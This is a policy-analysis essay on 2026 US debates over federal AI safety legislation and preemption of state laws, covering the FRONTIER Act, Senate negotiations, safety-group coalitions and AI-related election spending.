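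The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists these terms for companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year:

- They would publish a safety plan, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.
- They would hire licensed outside auditors, who would check both whether the company followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough.
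- They would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. It would have let the center license auditors and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to pass or keep laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audits and safety plans would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Advocates would therefore have avoided the problem they had under the chemicals law, where only their half of the bargain needed renewal.

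Bullock argues that the federal duties would have been stronger than the state laws they copied. Illinois requires audits, but developers hire and pay the auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by causing developers the least trouble. A federal agency could write rules against conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's licence. California's law sets no minimum standard for safety plans, but the Commerce Department could have set one. Bullock cites xAI's short, general plan as an example of what California's law allows.

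The draft also did not clearly require a developer to fix problems an auditor found, and it protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law. An employee who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment would have had no federal protection.

Bullock objected mainly to the breadth of the preemption clause. No existing preemption statute uses its phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would displace the three frontier safety laws, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still "net-negative as written". Bullock would have considered a one-to-one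 exchange of state audits and incident reports for federal ones "a very reasonable compromise".

### The groups' case against it

In the first days of June, before the draft deal came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. After its release, ARI's president, Carson, argued that the draft turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling and would stop states from responding to new harms. He added that state legislators had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) described the draft as freezing state laws that protect children, workers and consumers.

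The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, was more measured. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the draft fell short of this because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection.

Groups with other priorities objected to what the draft left out. According to CNA, the consumer organisation Public Citizen said the missing subjects included discrimination in housing and jobs, AI companions and deepfakes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away present and future protections "for nothing in return".

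Haworth is wrong to say the bill offers nothing, because it includes federal audits with fines of $1 million a day. Some of the other objections concern laws that the sponsors meant to leave alone, since most state rules on child safety and discrimination deal with how companies use AI. But companies could have asked a court to read the clause more broadly than the sponsors did. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. Their fear was reasonable, because no one could say much about what the key phrase meant.

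Opposition to the draft extended well beyond safety groups. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised its preemption clause, and the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the draft's supporters included two trade associations, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council.

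### Leicht's criticism

In *The Flood*, Leicht accuses the safety groups of refusing real gains in order to keep a broad alliance together. ARI's advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules, which included the audits that safety groups had failed to get in California.

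Leicht thinks two decisions led to this. The groups had decided to defeat early deals because they expected better ones later. They had also committed to the alliance that beat the moratorium. Most of its members, such as child safety groups and unions, would never accept the loss of state powers in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk alone.

Leicht concedes that the June draft would probably have failed anyway and that neither decision was unreasonable in itself, but argues that the real harm is to later bills. A politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or labor might see the attack on Trahan and decide to avoid the subject.

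All four of the other House members who had joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft, two from each party, put their names to the bill that followed. That is some evidence against Leicht's argument, though there would be no record of a representative whom the advertisements scared off in June.

The criticism of the alliance is harder to answer. If a safety group can accept only deals that also satisfy child safety groups and unions, those allies can veto deals that advance goals they don't share, and they have no particular reason to use that veto carefully. But a group that abandoned its allies for a draft with little chance of passing would have lost their help and probably got no law.

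### Preemption in exchange for child safety laws

Within a few days the White House was making an offer that could have separated those allies from the safety groups. It would support several bills that members of Congress wanted if they accepted preemption of some state AI laws. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Blackburn was leading the talks. The package included three measures:

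- the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms new responsibilities towards minors;
- the NO FAKES Act, against unauthorised digital copies of people;
- age verification requirements.

None of this would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but it would have given child safety groups and performers much of what they wanted, and so a reason to stop opposing preemption. AI safety groups might then have had to defend the state laws with far fewer allies. ARI may have stayed loyal to the alliance earlier that month partly to discourage such a separate deal, although nothing in its statements shows this.

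The harm the exchange would have done to frontier safety laws depends on wording that nobody published. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that Blackburn's office described the preemption as based on subject matter, so that the federal package would displace only state laws on the topics it covered. On that reading, California's SB 53 would have survived, because the package had nothing on catastrophic risk. But industry would then have gained fairly little and might have pressed for broader language later in the talks.

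The exchange faced several obstacles. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that supports preemption, considered the child safety bills flawed and wanted Congress to pass preemption separately. House Republicans were preparing their own package, probably without the duty of care in the Senate's version. President Trump met Republican senators about the plan on 20 July, but the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026). The package had not become law by early December.

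### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan told reporters on 9 June that she was open to changes (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026). On 23 July, she and Obernolte introduced a revised bill. They had divided the June draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee, and put most of the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The new preemption clause was close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock had suggested. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers in three areas that the federal law would cover: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Laws protecting minors, rules about how people use AI and laws of general application would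 stay in force.

The bill also changed the safety rules by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power not mentioned in the June draft's summary. A first order could last 45 days and a full one 90 days, after which the Secretary would need new evidence to renew it. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. An auditor who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

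This was a distinctive goal of safety groups, and no state had enacted it. But companies also had a reason to like the clause, because it would be the federal government's only way to restrict a model on those grounds. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model from public use, with no hearing and little warning. A developer that feared a repeat might well prefer a procedure with deadlines and a judge.

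Not every change favored the safety groups. The June draft would have made every covered company hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safety plan was adequate. The FRONTIER Act kept that requirement only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own plans. But the bill also lowered the revenue threshold for the basic duties from $500 million to $50 million, provided that a company had spent $1 billion on AI, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers that the June draft would have missed. The safety bill dropped the whistleblower section, possibly because another committee handles employment law.

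The sponsors may also have lengthened preemption while narrowing it. Their summary of the June draft includes a three-year limit on the loss of state powers, but their summary of the FRONTIER Act includes none. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, was still criticising a three-year provision in December, so close observers seem to disagree about whether the limit remains. If the clause has no end date, the states would lose fewer powers than under the June draft, but the loss might be permanent.

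Several people who had disliked the June draft praised the new bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode found it "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Leicht thought it worth fighting for. These comments come from a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, which would not have included harsh ones. ARI does not appear in the release. One supporter, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, but agencies miss deadlines, as happened under the chemicals law.

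The bill then waited in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

### The Senate talks

In September Cruz, who had written the Senate's moratorium, was discussing rules stronger than the FRONTIER Act's. He and Thune were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week.

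According to aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters, the bill would have created a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of unsafe models, and developers could have challenged those decisions in federal court (Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, and sent government auditors to test its products (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon.

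Republican leaders in the Senate were considering federal versions of two clauses from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years before. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that these terms were still under discussion and had been described only anonymously, and that the senators had published no text by the middle of September. Negotiators could easily give up clauses they were only "aiming" for.

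The talks faltered within days. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns and that negotiators disagreed about how far to go. On 14 September President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible" (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

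According to Newsquawk, the Washington news outlet Punchbowl reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If the report is accurate, the developer that most openly supports regulation helped delay a federal safety bill. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic found the terms too strict, too weak or too hard on the states.

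### Trahan's outline after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act in which preemption would be only a floor. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarised a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast noted at the end of the month that she had not yet released the full text.

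A federal floor leaves a practical problem for the courts. Suppose the federal law requires incident reports within 15 days and annual audits, while a state requires reports within three days and no audits. Someone has to decide whether to judge if the state law is "more protective" as a whole or to compare the two laws clause by clause. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raised the question of who would decide.

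The table lists the proposals in order. It leaves out the December 2025 executive order because that order offered nothing and could not displace any state law by itself.

| Date | Proposal | Federal safety content | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate moratorium | None | Almost all laws specific to AI, for ten years |
| 29 June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz compromise | None | The same for five years, with exceptions for child safety and likeness laws that passed a burden test |
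| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors, fines of $1 million a day, money for the federal AI center | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years |
| June–July 2026 | White House exchange | None on catastrophic risk; laws on child safety and digital copies | Laws on the subjects in the package, by Blackburn's account |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Plans, reports and audits, with the strictest audits for the largest companies; emergency power to stop models | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports; no time limit in the official summary |
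| September 2026 | Senate talks | Duty of care, government auditors, power to block releases | Laws on certain severe risks |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's outline | FRONTIER Act plus wider incident reports and rules on self-improving AI | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

### Did refusing improve the terms?

Judging by the table, waiting looks very successful. A group that accepted the five-year moratorium would have got nothing, and one that endorsed the June draft would have missed July's narrower preemption and November's floor.

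But the last row, Trahan's outline, differs from most of the others because it is so far only what one sympathetic Democrat would like, and it doesn't show that anyone on the other side would agree. Obernolte, a Republican who had wanted the moratorium, showed that he would accept the FRONTIER Act's terms by putting his name on it. The fair comparison is between proposals with a Republican sponsor, which run from the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act. The Senate talks might extend that series, but they never produced a bill.

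The improvement from June to July is the best evidence that objections worked. Trahan's office says the sponsors spent seven weeks using feedback to narrow preemption and sharpen the audits. Control of Congress did not change in those weeks, and the public already favored more regulation. In an Annenberg survey earlier in the year, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

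The government forced Anthropic's model off the market on 12 June, during those seven weeks, and a supporter quoted in Trahan's July release cited new cases of AI systems behaving in ways their developers had not intended. Those events could easily explain why the sponsors added an emergency power, but they don't explain the narrower preemption well, because a frightening incident is no reason to leave a state's training-data law alone. Complaints from people who wanted to keep state laws explain that change much better.

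It is less clear whose complaints mattered. ARI's advertisements gave Trahan a reason to want a different clause. Bullock and others told her which clause would satisfy them, and the institute that asked for a delay in preemption said that many groups' suggestions had been included in the text. Outright refusal and detailed criticism may have worked only in combination. The sponsors may also have always expected to give up some of the June clause, since they had published the draft to collect objections. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart without drafts from the intervening weeks or interviews with the sponsors' staff.

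Refusing in June probably did advocates little harm in the short run. They could not have secured the deal just by saying yes, although the earlier calculation about waiting assumed they could. Neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders, House Democrats were building their own agenda, and the White House was pursuing its exchange with Blackburn. An endorsement might even have hurt advocates later by making the broad preemption clause everyone else's starting point, as SB 53 became in New York.

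The refusal would look worse if Congress stayed deadlocked for years. Bullock argues that a federal agency needs a long time to hire experts and learn to regulate, so each year without a law also delays when the government could handle a more dangerous system.

Incidents better explain the autumn's proposals. The Senate talks gained urgency after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LaCasse (2026) reported that the resignation was the main motive for the bill and that concern was growing in both parties after recent cyber incidents. AI-related shares fell worldwide when heads of several large companies called for slower development. None of this depended on what ARI had said about a House draft in June. But by opposing earlier deals, the groups had kept preemption available to trade when senators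 became interested.

The election probably explains the timing of the November outline. Trahan had defended a single national framework in the summer, then proposed a floor 16 days after her party won the House. AI seems to have mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, though a question that combines the two also picks up anger about electricity bills. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Both results help a safety bill, but neither shows whether voters want states or Congress to regulate developers.

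Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so most bills will still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They will also need the signature of President Trump, who in September preferred a voluntary accord with the heads of the main AI companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Nat Purser, who works on policy at the auditing institute, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers of CCIA questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

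## Public campaigns, broad alliances and election spending

While Congress argued over preemption, safety groups also sought power without making concessions. Some told lawmakers bluntly that AI could kill everyone, some formed an alliance with unions and churches, and some spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. A group that succeeds at any of this needs to bargain less and can expect better terms when it does.

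### Talking about extinction first

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan behind ControlAI's campaign, argued in February 2026 that other groups should work the same way. Alfour divides winning over a politician into four steps: getting attention, informing, persuading, and finding something the politician can do. In Alfour's view, most AI policy groups worry far too much about persuading. They avoid the word "extinction" for fear of sounding extreme, and ask for something modest instead. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step, since politicians also care about staying alive, and most of those ControlAI meets have never heard of superintelligence. Alfour therefore recommends that groups inform every politician about the risk and the laws that would reduce it, and consider practical compromises only after that.

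This argument is partly moral. Alfour considers a group's staff dishonest if they fear extinction but talk to legislators only about better tests, whatever those tests achieve. Counting votes can't settle that claim, but Alfour also argues that candour works, which is easier to check.

By February, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 had signed its statement. The House of Lords had held two debates in January, one that began with extinction risk and one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour credited the campaign with both debates, but no law had followed.

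One critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. The other signatories sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The statement is also fairly mild and doesn't ask for a ban. Its signatories agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, that superintelligent systems would endanger security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. The critic looked up five signatories at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. A parliamentary motion about harmful chatbots had attracted 33 MPs that same month, so 35 signatures on a statement of concern about AI may not be hard to get.

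Alfour replied that the count was meant to show that politicians had listened to talk of extinction, despite experts' warnings that they would not. Alfour accepted that there were statements but no laws, and described the aim as a series of public actions, each harder than the last.

Alfour's prediction seems to be right, but the signatures are much weaker evidence that candour achieves more than a modest request would have, because nobody made the modest request to a similar group of lawmakers. Those who agreed to a briefing may also have already been more worried than their colleagues. And signing carries almost no political risk, while voting for binding rules can lose a politician the goodwill of party leaders and a large industry.

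Better evidence that candour works may come from the United States. In February, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, met Bernie Sanders at their research institute in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Seven months later, Sanders announced the bill to ban superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had not softened their message, and Sanders went well beyond signing a statement. But he has campaigned against billionaires for decades and probably needed less persuading than most other senators would.

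A group that followed Alfour's order of work and refused to discuss compromises until it had briefed all 650 MPs would have no say in any bill that came up in the meantime. At 150 a year, the briefings would take more than four years, unless the campaign grows as Alfour expects. Candour doesn't require that refusal, because a lobbyist can tell a committee chair that AI might cause human extinction and, in the same meeting, explain which audit clause the group would accept.

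### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Politicians may pay more attention to organisations whose members vote in their districts. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). The signatories included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Among the individuals who signed were Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser; and Marc Rotenberg, who had opposed any wiretapping bill in 1994.

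ControlAI, Encode and PauseAI joined as organisations. The Center for AI Safety and ARI did not, though some of their staff signed as individuals. The full list is very long, but its length means little because it includes a photography business, a tutoring company and several names listed twice.

Seven of the Declaration's 33 principles are about keeping humans in charge. One repeats the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Others call for off-switches and independent review of highly autonomous systems. Most of the rest cover matters such as monopolies, privacy, family life, chatbots that children become attached to, and criminal penalties for some executives. In effect, unions and churches endorsed the prohibition on superintelligence, and safety groups endorsed their allies' demands in return.

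The signatories are allies who traded support for one another's principles, but so far they have given up little in return. They did not have to rank the principles or promise to insist on one another's. Project Liberty Institute, which signed, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

Supporters of such alliances think jobs and child safety can get extinction risk onto the agenda, and they can point to how few people the subject attracts alone. Transformer reported that a March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group that signed the Declaration, thinks lost jobs, surveillance and data centers are all symptoms of the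 same problem, that nobody can hold the companies' owners to account. McCoy argues that Congress will write AI laws for whichever constituencies organise, and that safety groups without allies will be left out.

Leicht fears the opposite, that a movement with many causes will drop extinction risk when a bill has to be cut down. Child safety rules and limits on data centers attract many supporters, but they may do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. Leicht also thinks a badly run popular movement could lose safety groups their two main assets, their credibility as experts and the public's general support for regulation.

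Polls give both sides some support. In the survey published with the Declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe, almost as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. But although people support a prohibition when asked about it, they put extinction at the bottom when they rank their worries. A union leader or parents' organisation choosing which clause to save would probably follow that ranking.

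By the end of 2026, several of the Declaration's demands closely resembled proposals in Congress. The table combines proposals described earlier with those in The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

| Demand in the Declaration | Closest federal proposal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Sanders's permanent ban | Announced |
| Off-switches | AI Kill Switch Act | Bipartisan proposal |
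| Independent standards and oversight | FRONTIER Act; Senator Cantwell's six principles, which include audits before release | Bill in committee; outline |
| Developer liability | Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would not displace state law | Discussion draft |
| Protection of children | Online safety bills for minors | Bipartisan bills |

The similarity does not prove that the Declaration produced any of these measures. The Kids Online Safety Act is years older than the Declaration, state bills had included audit requirements since 2024, and the match between the off-switch principle and the AI Kill Switch Act is based mainly on the Act's title.

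Still, the table counts against the simplest version of Leicht's worry. Safety groups spent 2026 in an alliance that talked a lot about children and jobs, yet catastrophic risk took up more of the federal proposals than in 2025. But displacement would probably happen at the end, when leaders decide what to cut. The National Law Review rates bipartisan measures, such as online safety for children and controls on chip exports, as the most likely to pass. The White House's summer offer to parents and performers might have tested the alliance, but it stalled before anyone had to choose. Nobody yet knows whether the unions and parents' groups would have rejected a good offer in order to protect the safety groups' clauses.

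### Money in the 2026 elections

Public First and Leading the Future tried to change which lawmakers would vote on these bills. Both have separate committees for the two parties. The table takes its totals and November results from NDTV Profit and its July count of primaries from CNBC.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
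| Backed candidates who had won their primaries by July | 25 of 26 | 10 of 11 |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings up to 20 October show lower sums, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Leading the Future spent about $34 million on primaries and general elections, compared with $39 million for groups that favor stronger safeguards. The networks' totals may include later spending, or spending these filings do not cover. By any count, the safety side at least matched its opponents, despite Leading the Future's head start. Elon Musk spent far more than either side, at over $445 million.

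They fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, was running for Congress in the 12th district, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Its Democratic committee spent about $8 million against him. Public First's Democratic committee spent about $15 million supporting him, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total from all pro-safety committees at $19 million. On 23 June, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

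The industry's network defeated Bores, who wrote a frontier safety law, while spending half as much as its opponents. But Lasher had been the favorite, had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. It is hard to see what Leading the Future gained on AI policy from having Lasher in Congress instead of Bores.

The attack may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was nowhere near the lead when Leading the Future chose its target in November 2025, and that being the industry's first enemy gave the campaign a boost. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who is not neutral, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before then. But Bores also received at least $15 million of supportive advertising, so the final 35% can't show how much of the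 rise came from the attack.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants legislators to expect an attack if they write AI rules without the industry, and Public First wants them to expect help. If Bores's defeat frightened Congress, the effect did not last long. A month later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and in September senators were discussing something stricter. State legislators with hopes of higher office may have been more frightened, but that would be hard to detect, because there is no record of bills they decided not to introduce.

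The victory also cost Leading the Future funding. Greg Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more money. Public First, meanwhile, helped elect two sponsors of AI laws to the House in November: Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI act. Its help for Wiener included $3 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

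### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future won 85% of its congressional races and Public First won 59%, but these figures mostly reflect which candidates each chose to support. If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats and had a 95% chance of winning without help, and the other eight had a 40% chance, then 38 of the 40 and about three of the eight would be expected to win even if the money had no effect. That total of 41 matches the actual result.

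The odds are invented, but actual spending has followed the same pattern. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarised an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future mostly lost where it did take risks, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Two committees close to the industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost despite that spending and Trump's earlier 18-point win in the state.

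Public First's record also depends on which candidates it chose. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican committee spent nearly $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and another $740,000 against one of his primary rivals. Singer won the nomination but lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed. Public First's Democrats did better, but so did Democrats it did not support. To estimate what the money achieved, one would have to compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began, or with the results of similar candidates whom neither network supported.

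A win also doesn't mean that voters chose a candidate's position on AI, because the advertisements often didn't mention it. One commercial for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, relied on praise from President Trump, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) found much the same in Texas with advertisements from both networks. Leaving AI out may be sensible campaigning, since voters in one survey reported in June ranked it 29th out of 39 issues, but a legislator elected on other issues can't claim a mandate for audits.

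Winning candidates may not act as their backers hoped, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that Public First put more than $1.6 million into Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina and that Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Foushee and Gottheimer both co-chair the House Democratic commission whose leaders dismissed the June preemption draft.

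Passing a law takes far more allies than stopping one, which is a more basic difficulty for safety groups. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded his opponents that they still needed 60 votes in the Senate. Some of those votes will have to be Republican, so election spending can improve safety groups' bargaining position, but they will still have to negotiate.

The spending also deepens safety advocates' dependence on Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action, the non-profit that Anthropic funds, passed nearly $10 million to the committee that supported Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Even if none of that was Anthropic's own money, voters who see "Anthropic-backed" in a headline are unlikely to make that distinction. In his victory speech, Lasher treated the two sides as two big AI companies.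 Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, would rather have no such committees but, since the law allows them, prefers that some of the money support regulation.

### Separate organisations or a united front

Leicht sees the safety groups' reliance on a few sources of money as part of a wider problem in the movement. Its organisations share funders, hire from the same programmes and back the same policies, so outsiders treat them as a single body and blame all of them for what one does. One of Leicht's examples is the fight over SB 1047, in which some groups gambled on passing a strong bill over the objections of a tech-friendly party establishment. When they lost, most of the others suffered for it.

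Leicht would therefore like to see some openly Republican safety organisations, whose staff could get jobs in a Republican administration, and others that are just as openly left-wing. Groups that report what scientists agree on would stay out of lobbying, and researchers would leave angry speeches to campaigners. Leicht also wants the groups to disagree in public, because that's the best evidence that they really are different. They might then find new donors, since many people who would never fund "AI safety" give to partisan or security organisations.

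John Sherman's career shows how this might work. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words. He now runs his own non-profit, where a reckless remark does less harm to advocates who have to meet senators. Still, this separation gives only limited protection. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, reporters found that the man accused had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Opponents can use a link like that to lump peaceful groups in with violent people, a risk that the experiments on radical flanks did not test.

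Leicht warns that variety also has to be genuine, because few people believe an organisation that only pretends to have its own politics. Public First's Republican and Democratic committees somewhat resemble Leicht's plan, but they have the same parent organisation and share some of its money.

Sherman wants more unity. "AI safety right now is islands," he told Transformer, and he would connect them by working with anyone who is worried about their children, their job or a data center next door. McCoy's argument also supports unity, since an industry with this much money will usually beat any one group that faces it alone. The strongest evidence for unity is the defeat of preemption in 2025.

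Unity also matters in negotiations, because an opponent can go to whichever group asks for least. Suppose ten safety groups would each endorse a federal law, with minimum terms ranging from 40 to 85 on the 0-to-100 scale. A trade association that needs one safety group's name on its bill will offer 40, then tell legislators that the movement is satisfied. If all ten had agreed to endorse nothing below 65, the association would have to offer 65 or go without an endorsement. Legislators who knew the groups well might discount an endorsement from the least demanding one, which gives the others a reason to disagree publicly, but most legislators don't follow the movement that closely.

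A common minimum gives every member a veto, including allies who care little about catastrophic risk, which was Leicht's complaint about the refusal of June 2026. Groups could reduce this problem by uniting only to block bad bills, as they did in 2025, and negotiating separately over new safety rules after telling one another what they plan to accept. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, makes that harder because it contains both the audits that safety groups want and the preemption that many of their allies oppose. A safety group that joins its allies in fighting the preemption therefore puts the audits at risk.
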